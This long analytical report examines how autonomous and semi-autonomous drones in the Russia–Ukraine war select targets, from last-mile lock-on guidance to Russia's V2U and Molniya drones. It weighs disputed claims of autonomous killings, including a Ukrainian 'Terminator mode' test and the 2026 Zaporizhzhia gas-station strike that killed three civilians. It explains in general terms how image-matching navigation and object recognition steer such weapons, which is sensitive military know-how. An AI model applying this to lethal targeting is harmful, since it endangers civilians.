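### Why jamming led to last-mile guidance

Meanwhile, both armies were adopting a simpler kind of automation on a far larger scale. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone depends on two radio links, one for sending commands and one for receiving video. A jammer can drown out either by transmitting noise on the same frequency. The links are weakest near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot and flying so low that hills and buildings block the signal. Valuable targets often have their own jammers too. A pilot can therefore fly a drone for several kilometres and lose contact with it in the last few seconds.

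Last-mile guidance covers those seconds. Russia and Ukraine had both been stepping up work on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group that tracks the war.

The software can be basic. Bondar described a version used on the Russian Molniya in which the operator locks on to a target and the computer then follows it by its movement and its contrast with the background, without determining whether it is a tank or a delivery van.

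This is one reason a person still chose the target. Software that follows a patch of contrast needs someone to select the patch first. The pilot could also usually still see the target when choosing it, because the link tended to fail later. Automating the last few seconds therefore solved most of the problem while leaving the choice to the pilot. Drones with more capable software, based on machine learning, still relied on an operator for tasks that included identifying a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

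Armies also had reason to distrust software that chose its own targets. Nover interviewed Bondar in 2025 about her research on Ukraine's forces for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Bondar said engineers could already build a weapon that found a target and decided to strike it, by combining a chip that recognised targets with another that flew the drone. Ukrainian units did not allow this because the software made too many mistakes. It once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not let the software decide whether to strike.

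Bondar stressed that they kept people in the loop more for safety than for ethical reasons. Ukraine had no law limiting military AI, and its ministry of digital transformation had published only a non-binding paper. The restraint could therefore weaken as the software improved.

Fibre-optic cable was another way to avoid jamming. The drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video without a radio signal. By September 2025 Russian units were attaching them to Molniyas, according to a later assessment by the Institute for the Study of War. One Russian military blogger gave the range as 20 kilometres. The cable's weight reduced the weight of explosives the drone could carry.

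A cable lets the pilot control the drone until impact, while last-mile guidance takes over once the target is in view. Neither helps much when a drone has to fly 60 kilometres through jamming and then find a target. At that distance, the planner can set the coordinates before launch, which works for a building but not for a moving truck, or let the drone search for a target itself.

### What drones could do by January 2026

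The New York Times published a long report on these weapons in early January 2026. Newser's summary, *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), describes several Ukrainian products that automate different parts of an attack. The Bumblebee, from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can dive on a target after losing contact with the pilot who pointed it there. NORDA Dynamics sells add-on modules that give cheap drones a similar ability. The Pasika system lets one operator manage dozens of drones.

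A pilot picks the target for the Bumblebee and for drones with NORDA's modules. Managing many drones at once does not by itself mean that the drones pick their own targets. Russia was also trying to have each pilot handle more drones. In August 2025 a source in its defence industry told the state news agency TASS that new software let an operator switch between several drones while the others cruised.

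According to Newser's summary, many of the new weapons still involved a human, at least to designate the target, but some developers acknowledged that their systems could already attack soldiers without human input. Other firms were building long-range drones that used computer vision to pick out oil tanks and air-defence radars. Oil tanks, like the propane tanks at a gas station, stay in one place and have a simple shape, so they are much easier for software to target than a soldier in a particular uniform.

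By then, weapons that could choose a target were no longer unusual. However, the developers mostly described what their weapons could do, and the summary does not mention a particular person whom a drone had killed without a human choosing the target.

### The Molniya's volunteer origins

The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya. Bondar traced the design to what Russians call the "people's VPK", or people's defence industry, a loose community of civilian engineers and volunteers who build equipment for the war. They made the first Molniyas in garage workshops from foam, plywood and commercial electronics, and worked closely with the soldiers who flew them.

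Many such projects stayed small, but the Russian government paid to expand production of the Molniya, and a company named Sudoplatov ran serial production. Its use in battle was first reported in May 2024. The Molniya-1 could fly 30 to 40 kilometres with a few kilograms of explosives, and the twin-engined Molniya-2 could fly up to 80 kilometres.

The Molniya initially cost about $300, according to Bondar, and about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. The usual estimate for a Lancet is about $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

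At that price Russia could afford to lose many drones while testing new software, and its factories were already making the design in large numbers. The big state contractors had less success with more ambitious plans. In 2021 Kronshtadt presented a concept for a swarm of small drones controlled by a larger one. Confusingly, it also called the small drones Molniya. Bondar found no evidence that the swarm ever reached the battlefield.

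All mass-produced versions of the volunteers' Molniya came with some basic AI, usually the lock-on guidance described above. Lock-on guidance could not have searched for propane tanks by itself because it does not recognise types of object. To recognise them, a drone needs a neural network trained on examples and a computer powerful enough to run it. Another Russian drone, the V2U, had both by 2025.

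### The V2U

The V2U is a propeller-driven loitering munition launched from a catapult. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, said it first noticed the drone in September 2024 at a public event in the Russian city of Kazan. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region.

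Much of what the public knows about the V2U comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist known as "Flash" who examines downed drones. In mid-May 2025 he estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day and using the flights to train the software.

Inside the V2U, the HUR found a Jetson Orin, the same type of small Nvidia computer that later turned up in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. The HUR said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The drone also appeared to navigate without satellites by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. According to Bondar, the computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that recognises and marks objects in an image.

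V2Us often fly in groups, and Beskrestnov noticed different colours painted on their wings. He thought the colours helped the drones recognise one another and hold formation. Bondar considered this plausible but unconfirmed. If he is right, each drone tracks its neighbours by camera, and the group can stay together without radio signals that an enemy could jam or detect. Bondar wrote that when air defences hit one drone, the others seem to respond to the danger by scattering and regrouping.

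The first V2Us that specialists examined contained a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which a pilot could use to fly the drone by hand. In September 2025 Beskrestnov reported at least three V2Us without a modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. Bondar likewise found modems in drones intercepted in June and July 2025 but none in those from October and November.

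These later drones had no modem, so nobody could have steered them or approved their targets in flight. That alone does not show that they chose targets, but they also carried a computer and a neural network for recognising objects, which would be of little use on a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates.

Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The V2U did not meet the stricter standard that she and Matt Mande later set in *Defining Autonomy*. But if it worked as she described, it was an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition well before the Zaporizhzhia strike.

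### Shaheds with cameras

The Shahed is a much larger, Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. Most Shaheds fly preprogrammed routes to fixed coordinates. In May 2025 reports circulated that Russia was controlling them in flight through the messaging service Telegram. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Beskrestnov dismissed this and said Shaheds did not send back video that way.

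But around June 2025, Russia began using a version called the MS, with a camera, a thermal imager and a radio modem. Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, wrote that summer that it also carried a Jetson Orin computer and could find and strike targets without outside commands. The Institute for the Study of War mentioned "AI components" in the MS but did not name the computer.

A Jetson can run software that selects targets, compares the terrain with a map, or keeps a camera trained on something an operator has picked. Accounts of how Russia used the MS suggest that operators picked the targets. On 1 October 2025 Russian sources published footage that reportedly showed one hitting a moving locomotive in Ukraine's Chernihiv region. A Russian military blogger said operators watched live video and chased such targets by radio control. Beskrestnov also described radio control, with a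 range of up to 200 kilometres, and thought its use was still limited.

An MS that lost its link might have been able to finish an attack alone, or even look for a new target, but no published account appears to document a case of either.

### Did a V2U kill civilians first?

The closest thing to a counterexample comes from Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2U drones had formed a circle above it and then dived. According to Long War Journal, he said they had apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a branch of Nova Poshta, a parcel company, and people at a nearby market, and selected them as targets. Bondar added that the attack was a departure from the drones' planned mission.

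If this account is accurate, autonomous weapons selected civilians as targets more than a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike. The weapons would also have targeted the people at the market directly, whereas the software in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly searching for a propane tank.

But the evidence that the drones chose their targets themselves is indirect. The attack came months before anyone reported a V2U without a modem, so a pilot could have directed at least some of the drones over the mobile network. Circling before a dive is consistent with either software coordinating a group or a pilot looking for a target. Beskrestnov could examine wreckage and watch how the drones behaved, but the published accounts don't include code or flight records from these seven drones.

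It is also unclear what the drones were looking for. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that software can learn to recognise armoured vehicles fairly easily, but both armies also travel in ordinary civilian cars. Long War Journal suggested that the V2U might have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, or that its programmers might have set it to attack civilian vehicles. In the second case the software would have worked as intended, and the fault would lie with the people who wrote the target profile.

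It is unclear from the accounts of the attack whether anyone was killed or injured. Calibre Defence called it an "attempted strike", and in September Beskrestnov said only that a drone had attacked a crowd in a market. Two later documents could give the impression that people died. Bondar's summary mentions continued use of the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", but her discussion of the drone gives no number, and "casualties" can mean the wounded. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists death among the types of harm. The entry contains AI-generated text, and its summaries of Ukrainian news stories mention attacks and injuries but no deaths.

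Reports of other strikes on Velykyi Burluk do not settle the question either:

- On 3 May 2025 a large attack on the centre of the village injured two women, aged 86 and 72, according to Petrenko (2025), in *Large-scale fire starts in Kharkiv Oblast due to Russian attack*. The report does not identify the weapons.
- On 22 May two drones hit the village at about four in the morning, when a market would have been empty. Ukrinform's *Russian Shahed drone attack destroys enterprise and administrative building in Velykyi Burluk* gives the preliminary finding that they were Gerans and says that there were no casualties.
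- On the evening of 22 July drones set the market on fire. Balachuk (2025), in *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones*, reported one injured woman but did not name the type of drone.

None of these matches Beskrestnov's description of seven V2Us attacking cars and people in May. Ukrinform also reported that Russian strikes across the Kharkiv region had killed one person on 21 May, but did not name the weapon.

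No public report appears to identify a civilian killed before July 2026 by a V2U or camera-equipped Shahed that had chosen its own target. The Insider likewise wrote in August 2026 that nobody had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests of drones with AI targeting. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that there were no such deaths. When a drone hits a market, rescue workers record the strike and how many people it hurt, but they may not know the drone's model, let alone how its software picked the target. Russia was launching dozens of V2Us a day, so one could have killed a civilian in what was recorded as an ordinary drone strike.

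## Ukraine's test of 2024, disclosed in June 2026: soldiers reported killed with no pilot

The claims from Gaza and Ukraine up to early 2026 lacked either a reported death or proof that the machine had chosen who died. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, told a reporter that drones with no pilot had found and killed Russian soldiers in one attack about two years earlier. New Scientist published the story on 10 June as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

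### Ten drones in "Terminator mode"

Kokhanovskyy, the chief executive of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, was speaking at a press event that Ukraine's embassy held in London. *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), from the military news site SOFX, gives one of the fuller accounts of what he said. The test involved ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. They flew three to five kilometres to a set area in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software looked for targets and attacked them.

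The drones had no radio link in this mode and sent back no video, so nobody could watch an attack or stop it. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. He also said it was only a test and that "we never implemented it" more widely.

The first part of the mission was a preprogrammed flight. The second part, as he described it, was autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because people chose the area and the time but not the soldier or the truck. It also fits the Pentagon's definition more clearly than the attack on the Zaporizhzhia gas station does, because any soldiers and vehicles on a stretch of front are a general class of target, not a discrete group an operator selected.

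"Everything it sees" can't be literally true, since the software could attack only what it recognised. Kokhanovskyy does not seem to have said which objects the developers had trained it on, or whether it could distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a rifleman from a medic. The choice of location may have avoided that problem. Smith points out in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that letting a machine select targets is easier to justify where a commander can assume that anyone moving is hostile. That assumption is much more reasonable on an emptied strip of front line than in a city.

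Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert and flight instructor, described a similar safeguard in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. He said the mode starts only when the drone has too little battery left to fly back to Ukrainian positions. That would protect the troops who launched it, but not a Ukrainian patrol ahead of them.

Svitan said "Terminator" was software that takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator, whereas Kokhanovskyy described a planned switch when the drone reached the area. If Svitan was right about this test, a drone that kept its link might have stayed under a pilot's control. But Svitan was explaining the technology in general and did not claim to have seen the test.

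### How the result was established

The ten drones provided no video, and no other recording shows the attack, so the testers sent in piloted drones to check the result. Kokhanovskyy summed up what those drones found as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck.

Their conclusion is plausible, because they had just sent ten armed drones to that area to attack whatever the software recognised. But artillery, mines and piloted drones were also killing soldiers and wrecking trucks around Bakhmut. Pictures of the same ground just before the test, or evidence of drone fragments beside the bodies, would help rule those out, but nobody has published either. The accounts of the test also do not give how long after the attack the inspection took place.

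The fate of most of the ten drones is also unclear. Several may have hit the same truck, while others may have found no target, missed or crashed. According to an Ars Technica article retold in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), nobody knew how well the drones had chosen and attacked targets compared with human pilots. Kokhanovskyy's promise that everything in the area would be dead is therefore better evidence of what the mode was meant to do than of how well it worked.

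According to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, Kokhanovskyy said that a Ukrainian military unit had carried out the test and that he was not present. He did not name the unit, and no member of it has spoken publicly. Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment.

The date of the test is also uncertain. Most accounts put it in 2024, two years before the interview, but they also place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in summer 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were on the attack at Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller counterattack, or he may have been off by a year. Without knowing the date or the unit, an outsider would struggle to match the deaths to Russian casualty records or to other footage of that part of the front.

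His motives don't settle whether to believe him. He makes drones and favours looser rules on autonomy, and a story about deadly software could help him with both. But he said the project had gone no further, and he was speaking at an event run by his government's embassy about something that government says it does not allow, so it seems less likely that he was advertising. The bigger weakness is that he was repeating what other people had told him.

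### "First" headlines, two months early

Many outlets treated the test as a historic first. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) included the phrase "first autonomous killings of humans". Wilkins went further in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, on the technology site Futurism, and called it "the first confirmed death" from a fully autonomous robot weapon. The word "confirmed" also appears in *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), a machine-written entry in the AI incident database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

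But neither the military nor any independent investigator had confirmed Kokhanovskyy's statement. SOFX's description of the test as the first "publicly acknowledged" case is easier to defend, because Kokhanovskyy, who came from the industry that supplied the weapon, said openly that no person had made the decision to attack. After Libya, the Kargu-2's maker and Turkish officials had insisted that people made that decision.

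Details changed as the story spread:

- "A couple" of soldiers became exactly two in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), and "several" in some Ukrainian reports.
- Wilkins described one drone instead of ten, and wrote that it had loitered for ten minutes, which was the length of the flight to the area.
- Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, wrote that the company had sent the piloted drones to check the result, although Kokhanovskyy had said that a military unit ran the test.
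- A photo caption in QOSHE's *Ukraine’s Drones Can Now Kill Without a Human in the Loop* (2026), a reposted column, credited the announcement to "Ukraine", while the first sentence below it credited a drone developer.

Several writers were more careful. *Line Crossed?* called the test, "if true", the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine had killed by its own decision. Ars Technica made the same reservation. Despite its headline, Tom's Hardware doubted that Ukraine was the first or only country to have let AI drones kill enemy soldiers. In August, a week before the Zaporizhzhia report, Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, still wrote "if confirmed" about the test in Small Wars Journal, and thought Kyiv would probably never confirm it.

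Tom's Hardware's doubt is reasonable. One unit's test stayed out of the press for two years, and others in Ukraine or Russia could have too, so a "first" in this field is only the first that someone has chosen to disclose.

### Ukraine's rule on the final stage

Kokhanovskyy said the drones had not gone into wider use because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026). Others at the press event said the government allows AI to help with all the earlier stages but requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming the target.

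The term "final stage" is confusing because it could also describe last-mile guidance. Ukrainian drones routinely use such guidance, so the ban can hardly cover it and makes sense only as a rule about who decides to strike.

The published accounts do not quote the rule or give its date, and they differ on its scope. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel, which might not cover vehicles or buildings. Kateryna Bondar said in 2025 that Ukraine had no law limiting military AI, so the rule is probably a ministry policy that officials could relax without a vote in parliament. Kokhanovskyy said the authorities were already discussing such a change with defence companies.

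It is also unclear whether the rule applied at the time of the test. If it did, the unit either had an exemption or broke the rule.

New Scientist asked Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in the test, about current practice. He said his unit always kept an operator in control and did not use drones that select and strike targets by themselves, and gave the protection of civilians as a reason. His statement is good evidence about his own regiment but weak evidence about what another unit may have tried two years earlier.

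Anthony King, a war scholar at the University of Exeter, gave a military reason for the same restraint, saying that human control was still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. Nobody repeated the test, which is equally consistent with disappointing results and with Kokhanovskyy's explanation that the rules prevented it.

The ministry has kept testing similar technology. In September 2026 it and Brave1, a state defence technology programme, tested drones that can detect and strike moving ground targets autonomously, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). Six of the seven companies passed, and their systems were recommended for procurement. The entry, also machine-written, does not make clear whether a person would still have to approve each target in combat.

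### Fedorov and the strikes in Crimea

At the end of July 2026 a much more senior figure, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. Fedorov had been defence minister for six months before President Volodymyr Zelensky fired him. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, added that the weapon had not gone into mass production.

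Fedorov was in a better position than Kokhanovskyy to know what the armed forces were testing. He was also one of the best-known advocates of such weapons. *Enter the killer robots*, a profile published that spring (Kramer, 2026), quoted him as calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons". By July he was considering a move to the private sector, and one of the employers he had in mind made a weapon like this.

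Kramer did not report any deaths from the Crimean strikes, or say when they took place or what they hit. The strikes are evidence that Ukraine has used a self-targeting drone in real attacks, but they do not support a competing claim to the first autonomous killing.

They do raise a question about the rule, because nobody can confirm a drone's target at the last moment if it has no radio link. The ministry may have exempted tests, or the ban may cover only attacks on people, as dev.ua's description suggests. The second explanation would fit what Fedorov's aides said in the spring, that the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. But a drone that dives on a truck or a radar can also kill anyone inside or nearby.

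### Why "civilians" still stands

The drones near Bakhmut could probably choose their own targets. Kokhanovskyy said they could, and the claim is technically plausible because the maker of the Saker Scout had advertised a similar ability in 2023. Smith argues that permission was a bigger obstacle than engineering, because Ukraine already had the computers, the software and a huge store of labelled battlefield video.

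Kokhanovskyy also described a specific attack in which the drones did so and people died, which is more than the UN panel reported about the Kargu-2 in Libya. But the claim that the drones killed them depends on an inspection after the attack, and outsiders cannot check it without the footage from the piloted drones, the software or a witness from the unit.

Those answers make the test the strongest rival to the Zaporizhzhia claim, because it is the only earlier case in which someone from the company or army behind a weapon has said that the weapon itself chose and killed people in a specific attack. If he is right, a drone guided by machine vision selected and killed people about two years before the gas station explosion, and any headline calling that explosion the first autonomous killing is wrong.

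Bondar's claim in August was narrower, covering only civilian deaths from a Russian drone. Even strong evidence that a Ukrainian drone killed soldiers would not contradict it.

The reported dead included no civilians, more because of where the unit sent the drones than because of any software feature Kokhanovskyy described. He did not describe any way for the software to recognise and spare a civilian. Some residents had stayed in Chasiv Yar as the fighting approached, and Ars Technica listed attacks on civilians among the risks of sending drones to hit anything in an area, though none were reported in this test.

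## The strike of 6 July 2026 and how the drone is said to have worked

Ukrainian news sites first reported the deaths of 6 July as the result of another drone strike on a gas station, on a day when a far larger attack on Kyiv dominated the news. The New York Times linked the deaths to a self-targeting drone seven weeks later. By then investigators could describe in some detail how such a drone was meant to work, but it is still unclear what this one was doing in its last few seconds.

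### What Ukrainian authorities reported in July

Russia had fired 68 missiles and 351 drones at Ukraine overnight, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, and by evening Kyiv had counted 15 dead. In Zaporizhzhia, attacks on gas stations began in the morning. At 9:57 the broadcaster 24 Kanal passed on a report from Ivan Fedorov, the regional governor, that drones had hit a station and injured three people. (The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, is a different man.)

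The first report of a death came at 17:23. Ukraine's State Emergency Service said a woman had died and at least ten people were hurt, one of them a child, according to KP.UA. Rescuers were still working at the station and revising the count.

About four hours later the governor said two people had been killed, an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man, and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. According to RBC-Ukraine, he said a "kamikaze" drone had hit the station grounds and damaged the cars there. The emergency service's updated count, which Glavnoe published at almost the same time, matched his. The injured were five women, three men and the boy, and five of the nine were in hospital.

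The emergency service said the attack happened in the morning, while Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* puts it in the afternoon. The afternoon is more likely. The morning reports mentioned three injured and no deaths, and rescuers would probably not still have been revising the toll at 17:23 if the drone had struck before ten. The service may have treated separate attacks that day as one.

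On 7 July Zaporizhzhia National University named the woman as Tetiana Bubynets. She was a second-year student of accounting and taxation who also worked and danced. "She had many plans and her whole life ahead of her," the university wrote in a tribute that OBOZ.UA reprinted. The authorities had given her age as 18, but later accounts give it as 19.

The 41-year-old man was Oleksiy Svirin. The third victim, Roman Karpiy, 48, is missing from the death tolls of 6 July but is named in August coverage, including The Insider's. He may have been one of the three injured men and died later. The count had already changed that way once, from one dead and ten injured to two dead and nine injured. Little else about Svirin or Karpiy is public.

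None of these July reports mentioned artificial intelligence or a drone that had missed its target. The gas station strike looked like part of the same bombardment as the attacks of the previous four days, when jet-powered drones hit a meat plant in Zaporizhzhia, guided bombs killed someone at a factory, and drones killed a worker at a branch of the parcel company Nova Poshta.

The governor announced two of the deaths within hours of the strike. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, wrote that the fatalities "have not been previously reported", but this is true only of their connection with the drone's software. Russia had not publicly acknowledged the incident when Gizmodo published *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* in August.

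### Tests since May

According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap design that began in volunteers' workshops, and they arrived in waves. Before 6 July, Ukrainian specialists had found wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Some drones failed to explode, so investigators had nearly complete aircraft to examine.

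Some information about the tests was public. Kramer reports, without giving a name, that an adviser to President Zelensky had written on social media that Russia was trying out self-targeting systems. In August, Euromaidan Press illustrated *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) with a picture it had uploaded in July. The caption describes an AI-equipped Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia and credits the video to General Cherry, a Ukrainian drone-maker.

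Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist known as Flash, had given a more general warning in his 2025 reports on the V2U, a different Russian drone. Later versions of the V2U also had an onboard computer and no link to a pilot.

### Gas stations as targets

The tests took place during a much wider campaign against Ukrainian gas stations, so it is hard to tell from the target alone whether a strike was one of them. A drone destroyed a WOG station in Zaporizhzhia on 21 June and injured one person, according to *Russians destroy petrol station in Zaporizhzhia* (Tunik-Fryz, 2026). Two days later another drone damaged a station there and injured a 23-year-old woman, according to UNN's *Russians attacked a gas station and a parking lot in Zaporizhzhia*. On 25 June the head of the state energy company Naftogaz said that several of its Ukrnafta stations had come under attack in the Zaporizhzhia,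 Mykolaiv and Dnipropetrovsk regions, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 7, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026).

The attacks continued after the deaths of Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy. On 9 July a drone set fire to another station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, UNN reported. In late July a Gerbera, a different type of Russian drone, damaged a station in the Chernihiv region, hundreds of kilometres to the north, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure almost 70 across Ukraine* (2026). After a strike near Kryvyi Rih killed an eight-year-old boy, a man and one of its employees, UKRNAFTA (2026) said that more than 30 of its stations had been destroyed in the first seven months of the year.

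Most of these attacks may well have involved ordinary drones, flown by a pilot or sent to fixed coordinates. But if Russia had been testing self-targeting Molniyas over the city since May, one of them could have caused another death, such as the one on 9 July, without anyone outside the investigation knowing. The strike of 6 July stands out because investigators have publicly linked its victims to a particular kind of drone.

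### How the drone found its way

Investigators say the drone used one kind of software to reach the gas station and another that was meant to find a target there.

Before launch, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular station and loaded pictures of the terrain into its computer. The drone had no antenna for a control link, so after launch nobody could send it a correction or receive its video. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* adds that the defenders therefore had no control signal to jam or take over.

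A drone without a pilot still has to calculate its position. It can estimate this from its speed and heading, but wind pushes it sideways and small errors accumulate. Satellite navigation normally corrects these errors, but both armies jam it. The stored pictures offered another way to correct the course. In image matching, software compares the camera's view with a picture of the ground where the drone should be, and looks for features that appear in both, such as a river bend or a road junction. If the junction appears to the left of where it should be, the drone has drifted right and has to steer left.

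This is roughly how a hiker navigates with a map and a church tower. Both methods can fail when fog or snow hides the landmarks, or when ploughed fields look alike.

Image matching only lets a drone compare its position with a route that people have already planned. It does not choose a target, and a drone that used nothing else would be on a preprogrammed flight.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. The published accounts do not describe any way for the drones to share information, and six drones launched a few seconds apart on the same route would arrive as a group even without coordinating.

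### How it was meant to pick a target

Near the station, a second kind of software, object recognition, was supposed to take over. It looks for any object of a given type, in this case probably propane tanks, rather than comparing the scene with a picture of one known place. Because it has learned from examples what such tanks look like, the attack's planners would not have needed a photograph of the tanks at this station or their exact location.

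Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Training in virtual reality would mean that at least some of the examples were computer-generated. Developers can use a simulation to show an object from any height and in any light, which is much easier than filming real gas stations from a diving aircraft. But a real station may contain things the simulation left out, such as a delivery truck with a rounded tank of its own.

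Once the software has found a match, the final approach works much like last-mile guidance, except that no pilot has marked the object.

Recognition also makes up for errors in navigation. A Molniya-1 carries only a few kilograms of explosives, so a strike ten metres from a tank may just damage the forecourt, while a direct hit could set off a much larger fire. If the drone flew to map coordinates, a slightly wrong estimate of its position could easily make it miss by ten metres. Kramer noted that a drone guided by recognition can be more accurate than a munition sent to fixed coordinates.

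Investigators say they know which types of object the drone was trained to recognise because they could read the code in its computer. But they could not observe it selecting a target, and Kramer described the exact target as "most likely propane tanks".

### The wall

The drone hit a wall and exploded without reaching a tank. The shrapnel killed Bubynets, who was running away, and the two men. The Insider wrote that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station. In July the governor said it had hit the station's grounds. That could still be right if the wall stood at the edge of the grounds, or he may have been relying on an early, less exact report.

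The accounts differ on what the drone was doing when it crashed. Kramer wrote that it was trying to navigate towards the gas station, which could mean it was still on the first part of its flight. Gizmodo described it as already targeting the propane tanks.

If the drone was still following the route, it hit the wall because of a navigation error or because it was flying too low, and its software may not have selected a target yet. A drone on an ordinary preprogrammed flight could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. In that case, an autonomous weapon would have caused the deaths, but not by attacking a target it had selected.

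If the drone had already selected a tank, the wall would have been an obstacle on the path that the software chose. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover or turn sharply, so even if its camera picked out a tank beyond the corner of a building, a wing could still catch the building on the way down. Software that is good at recognising tanks can also be poor at detecting obstacles.

In both cases the drone was flying without a pilot, and neither the planners nor the software had singled out the three people who died. Nobody has published a record of the drone's last moments that would show which stage it had reached.

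### How long the software's part lasts

The drone picks its target during a very short part of its flight. Accounts of the strike do not give the drone's speed or the distance at which it began to search, so any estimate of how long this took is only illustrative. At 100 kilometres an hour, a plausible speed for a small propeller-driven aircraft, a drone would cross the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds and the last 500 metres in 18. The last 300 metres would take 18 seconds at 60 kilometres an hour and about seven at 150.

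In those seconds, the software has to find a tank, select it as the target and steer the drone towards it. A pilot would not have much longer for the final dive, but would already have been watching the approach.

The planners made their last decision much earlier. At 100 kilometres an hour, a flight of 30 kilometres, about the range of the smaller Molniya, takes 18 minutes. An empty station could fill up in that time. The planners may not have looked at the station that day, because terrain images can be weeks or months old.

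The software could make up for this only if someone had designed it to. A program trained to detect only tanks treats a person as part of the background. Developers can also train such systems to recognise people, but investigators have not said publicly whether this one could, or whether detecting a person would have changed what it did.

### What people decided and what the software decided

The investigators' account divides the attack into decisions that people made before launch and others that they left to the drone.

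| Decision | Who or what made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| To attack Zaporizhzhia, and this gas station | People | Before launch |
| Which route to fly and which terrain images to load | People | Before launch |
| Which types of object the drone could attack | People | During training |
| How to correct the course | Software | During the flight |
| Which object at the station to hit | Software, if the drone got that far | Near the station |
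| What path to take to that object | Software | In the last seconds |
| Whether to call off the attack | Nobody | Impossible after launch |

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Kushnikov's phrase "preprogrammed tool" describes a different part of how the drone works, so it need not contradict Minaiev's account.

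Kushnikov's description is the better guide to responsibility for the attack. People, not the software, chose a gas station over a barracks and a weekday over the middle of the night, and those choices put civilians in danger. Minaiev's description fits the final choice of object, which determines whether the drone meets the ICRC's definition.

It is also unclear how much freedom the software had, because the published accounts do not explain what the drone would have done if it had found two tanks or none. It might have dived at the station's coordinates, flown on in search of something else or attacked the next type of object on its list. A drone that flies on could strike farther from the place people chose than one that falls back on fixed coordinates.

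### Recruitment centres and the motive for the tests

Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed the autonomous drones at military recruitment centres as well as at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations. They did not explain how the drones found the centres. Propane tanks look much alike everywhere, but a recruitment centre can be an ordinary office building with no distinctive shape, so a drone would probably need its coordinates or a picture of that particular building. People would then have chosen the exact target in advance, so those strikes may have been less autonomous than the ones on gas stations.

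Russia's reasons for wanting such drones are clearer than its reasons for trying them on these targets. The drones are immune to radio jamming and need no pilot after launch, and Kramer noted that pilots have become prime targets.

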